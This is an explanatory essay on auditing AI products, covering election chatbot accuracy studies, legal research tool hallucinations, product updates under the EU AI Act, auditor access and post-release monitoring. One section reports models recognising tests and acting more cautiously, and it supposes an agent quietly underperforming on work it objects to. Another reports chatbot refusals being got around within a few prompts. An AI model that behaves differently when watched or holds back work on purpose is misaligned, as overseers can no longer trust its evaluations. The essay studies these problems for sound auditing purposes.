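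Testing each part separately doesn't solve the problem, because the parts affect one another. Neumann and Singh give the example of a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another firm's software classifies the case as a crisis. The language model then writes a reply suited to someone in crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about the employee, who had only had a stressful week. An auditor who tested only the language model would probably have approved its reply.

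Comparing access through the API with access through the chat interface can still show where a product's safety comes from. In early 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues gave 30 suicide-related prompts to five widely used models to find out whether safer behaviour comes from the model or from safeguards in the chat interface. This matters to companies that build their own products through the API, because they may not get the chat interface's safeguards.

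### Seven chatbots and the voting rules

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search services. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on 151,872 answers about 63 close races. The researchers copied common questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the questions resembled what people type.

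In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers to these questions were outdated or inaccurate, compared with about a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

NPR covered the test in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic objected that the researchers did part of their work through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them comparable.

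This kind of comparison is the right response to the objection, but how much it shows depends on the number of answers compared. Suppose Claude's error rate is one in three through the API and one in five on the website. With 50 answers from each, researchers would detect the difference only about one time in three. They would need about 170 from each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would also need to ask the same questions at about the same time, since both the rules and the product can change.

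*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a second audit, found a similar order. It tested six models in June on election rules in ten states. In English, 89% of GPT-5.5's answers were accurate and complete, compared with 64% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. But it also reached both models through an API, so the agreement between the audits can't settle the dispute about the website. The researchers turned on web search and set each query's location to the relevant state, to come closer to what a voter would see. They still warn that an API may lack the consumer product's instructions, filters and election safeguards. Their 64% also isn't comparable with the nonprofit's one in three, because they counted incomplete answers against a model and chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute.

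Even if Anthropic is right about the safeguards, the API results are useful to some people, such as a county election office that built its own assistant through the API and would want to know how Claude answers without the website's protections. A test of the website is better evidence for voters who use Claude there.

NPR's own test shows that the length of the conversation also matters. Its reporter asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York races, and all five declined at first. After two or three prompts, often including a remark that the user was in a hurry, four of them listed candidates for a liberal and for a conservative voter. A test that stopped after one question would have recorded five refusals. OpenAI replied that the experiment deliberately sought a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That objection is fair if the result is used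 as a failure rate, but the test does show that the refusals were easy to get around.

### Which legal research tool was tested

An earlier dispute over legal software was about the product itself. In 2023 vendors began selling research tools that retrieve cases and statutes before a language model writes an answer. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, and Thomson Reuters said its approach avoided hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024).

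The researchers wrote 202 legal questions and registered their design in advance. Some questions were about current doctrine, some were about a particular court or a recent change in the law, and some contained a false premise. One question was why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in a case where she had joined the majority. The researchers graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it.

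By this definition, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters product, on 33%, and GPT-4 without a legal database on 43%. Retrieval therefore seems to have helped, but by much less than the advertising implied. LexisNexis replied that its promise covered the linked citations, not every statement in an answer. A link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the sentence citing it, so the vendor's claim could be true and still make a lawyer overconfident.

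The first version of the study did not include the 33% figure because the researchers had tested Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, which draws on practice guides. The company objected that this was the wrong tool for general legal research, and the researchers replied that it had refused them access to the right one. Thomson Reuters then granted access. Its preferred product hallucinated about twice as often as the practice-guide tool, but it also answered 42% of the questions accurately, compared with about 20% for the practice-guide tool, which often gave no complete answer.

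Thomson Reuters also said that its internal tests, based on how customers use the product, found about 90% accuracy. The Stanford questions were meant to be challenging, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. To decide which figure is closer to what its lawyers would see, a law firm would need to know how often they ask each kind of question.

Later tests found better results, but mostly for other products. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three specialist tools and ChatGPT with lawyers on about 200 research questions. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the test couldn't show whether their error rates had fallen. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned law students to work with a retrieval-based tool called Vincent AI, with OpenAI's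 o1-preview or without AI. The students who used Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as those without AI. This experiment was closer to real use, because students could catch the tool's mistakes before handing in their work. The Stanford percentages are now mainly of historical interest, since all these products have changed.

### How updates date an audit

A product can change without a new name or an announcement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares how chatbots behave through APIs and in chat interfaces, and warns that even a named model can change over time. The researchers tested GPT-5 through the API in August and again in October, and saw what the paper's project page calls a complete reversal of its behaviour. An auditor who had tested it only in August would have reported conclusions that no longer held by October.

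Companies often have good reasons for such changes. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently updated the default instructions on Claude's website to improve its responses to requests for voting advice, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. If the changes worked, earlier audits make the products look worse than they now are.

The European Union's AI Act addresses this problem for high-risk systems. Once the duties apply, a provider that substantially modifies such a system must repeat the conformity assessment. Under Article 3, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

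Suppose Birch, the hypothetical provider of a recruitment assistant, starts using it to score employees for promotion as well. If the first assessment covered only recruitment, this is a new purpose and Birch needs a new assessment. Replacing the foundation model might not require one if Birch had planned and documented the replacement and shown that the assistant would still meet the requirements. For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act explicitly exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider specified in advance. A plan to "update the model periodically" would cover almost any change, so an auditor should check how precisely the provider described the planned changes.

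Small changes can also add up. Birch's assistant originally shortlisted 184 of 200 qualified applicants in its test, and the threshold was 170. Suppose each update makes it miss two more. Each loss of one percentage point may look harmless, but after eight updates the assistant shortlists only 168 and falls below the threshold. Birch may never notice if it compares each version only with the one before, so it should compare each version with the one it assessed.

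In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) describes a harder case. A hospital's triage system performs well until an outbreak changes the mix of patients. The provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its outputs. Meanwhile, the hospital's engineers make further changes outside the provider's direct oversight. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians want a full reassessment.

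Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same only while its function, the commitments about how it should work, and how well it meets them do not change. On this view, the triage system is probably a new one even though its accuracy is stable, because the fairness constraints and explanations changed the commitments. The proposal makes the reasons for a decision easier to inspect. It would also be strict if providers applied it literally, since even an improvement in how well a system meets its commitments would make it a new system.

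Ferrario also argues that the Act has no test of its own for whether two systems in use at the same time count as the same system. The Act doesn't govern the voting dispute, but the same question arises there about Claude's API and website. For a question about polling deadlines, they count as one system only if their differences don't affect how reliable the answers are.

### When a model recognises a test or objects to the work

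Even when every part of the audited product matches the one people use, the model may behave differently if it sees signs that it is in a test. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce reported on an experiment in which researchers kept the tasks the same and varied who appeared to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer models no longer show this, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

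In its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that the model often said it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. This is better evidence that recognizing a test affects behavior than the remarks alone, because a model might mention a test without acting any differently.

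An airline's agent might follow the refund policy more carefully with invented passengers than with real ones. It may be able to distinguish them because made-up records can look artificial and test conversations often follow a pattern. The airline could replay anonymised requests from real passengers alongside the invented ones and compare how often the agent breaks the policy in each set. If the rates differed, the airline would still have to check that the two sets were equally difficult.

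A model might also do worse work because it objects to the work's purpose. Suppose a company tests an agent that writes debt collection letters, and the letters are poor. The model may be unable to write better ones, or it may be holding back without saying so. The company can't tell which from the score alone.

An auditor could ask the model to draft the same letter many times, with different stated purposes, and compare the quality of the drafts. If the drafts were consistently worse for one purpose, task difficulty would be an unlikely explanation, because the task was the same.

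### What auditors may see, who pays and who may publish

An outsider who only sends questions to a product may not know which version answered, what instructions it had or whether a filter replaced the reply. That is a practical reason to give auditors more access. Casper and colleagues oppose relying on black-box access. They argue that access to a model's internal workings allows stronger tests and helps explain failures, and that auditors can use documents about its development to decide where to look. The legal research dispute adds another reason, which is that a vendor that controls access can influence which product outsiders test and then object that they tested the wrong one.

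In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. According to Krywko, the evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and the right to publish their findings. The proposal covers model developers rather than airlines or hospitals, but auditors of applications face the same questions about access and independence.

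Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main reply in its title. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none: "These auditors need access to people, primarily." Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Access makes a sound audit possible but doesn't guarantee one. If an airline handed over every conversation its agent has ever had, the auditor would still need someone to explain the fare rules, the booking records to check the refunds, and a defensible way to choose and grade a sample.

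Close access can also weaken independence. Chiodo worries that evaluators with a desk and a badge at the company will make friends with the staff and find it hard to criticise them. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators would reduce this risk, but new ones would need time to learn how the company works. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science.

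Payment creates a similar difficulty. Under New York's hiring law, employers or vendors hire their own auditors, who have an interest in being hired again. OpenAI funded the first study of Penda's clinical assistant and took part in the analysis. Funders with no product to sell can also influence an audit through the questions they choose. According to Gardner, the voting study included attacks on Democratic candidates in ten close races, so its results on attacks may not hold for attacks on Republicans. A regulator could weaken the link between payment and findings by choosing the auditor and charging the company, but it would need enough expertise to choose well.

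The right to publish matters because readers otherwise see a biased selection of audits. Some auditors in New York said that clients had paid for audits and not published them. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any right to redact defeats the purpose, and Edwards expects commercial and political motives to affect what companies redact. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report could reveal how to bypass a filter or include a patient's records. A company could let an outsider review each redaction, and the report could mark where text is missing.

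De la Fuente and colleagues offer researchers their full set of answers and grades on request. A company that disputes a grade can then point to the answer, and other researchers can ask the same questions on the company's website.

### What monitoring after release adds

Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue that occasional audits can't keep up with systems that change often and answer different users differently. Outsiders also can't find out what a chatbot would have answered last month if nobody asked it then. They want researchers to put the same questions to chatbots daily or weekly and save the answers. Their project, AI Watchman, does this each week for hundreds of topics. In September 2025, while Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion medication, it measured a rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion. The refusals returned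 to normal a week later, so a single audit before or after that week would have missed the change.

Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that such data can't prove what caused a change. Some changes may be due to chance. If researchers test 300 topics each week and flag every change that would occur by chance 5% of the time or less, they should expect about 15 false alarms a week. They can reduce false alarms by repeating the flagged questions immediately, before the company changes the system again.

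Monitoring can also reveal changes in what a product retrieves. In October 2026 the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated survey data. Innovating for the Public Good's *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers* (2026) reports that the firm's figures had appeared in chatbots' answers about 15 races. The firm had released a series of polls during the autumn, so an audit in early summer couldn't have caught them. Because the nonprofit had been collecting answers for months, it could search them for the firm's figures once the fraud became known. It also found that in October the chatbots had sharply reduced their use of social media as a source.

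Outside monitors choose their own questions without knowing how often people ask them, but the companies know. Anthropic told NPR that in one week of September, about 0.01% of US Claude conversations contained a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Even at that rate, ten million conversations would include about 1,000 with such a request. The figure helps readers judge how much a failure matters, but outsiders can't check it without access to the company's records.

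Steinhardt objects to relying on samples of real conversations because they don't help anyone anticipate new problems. An airline, for example, needs to find out that its agent mishandles mass cancellations before a storm causes them, which a simulation makes possible. Monitoring works better as a check on the audit's predictions. The airline can rerun the audit's cases after each update to see whether the agent has changed, and review a random sample of live conversations to see whether passengers now ask for different things. If live results get worse while results on the original cases stay the same, then probably either the cases no longer represent the agent's work or the agent behaves differently with real passengers.

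Conversation records often don't show what happened afterwards. A voter who received the wrong deadline may close the chat satisfied and discover the mistake at the polling station. To count such failures, researchers would have to contact a sample of users after the election, with their consent, and ask whether they managed to vote. They would also need a comparison group that had looked up the rules another way, since people who don't use a chatbot also miss deadlines.
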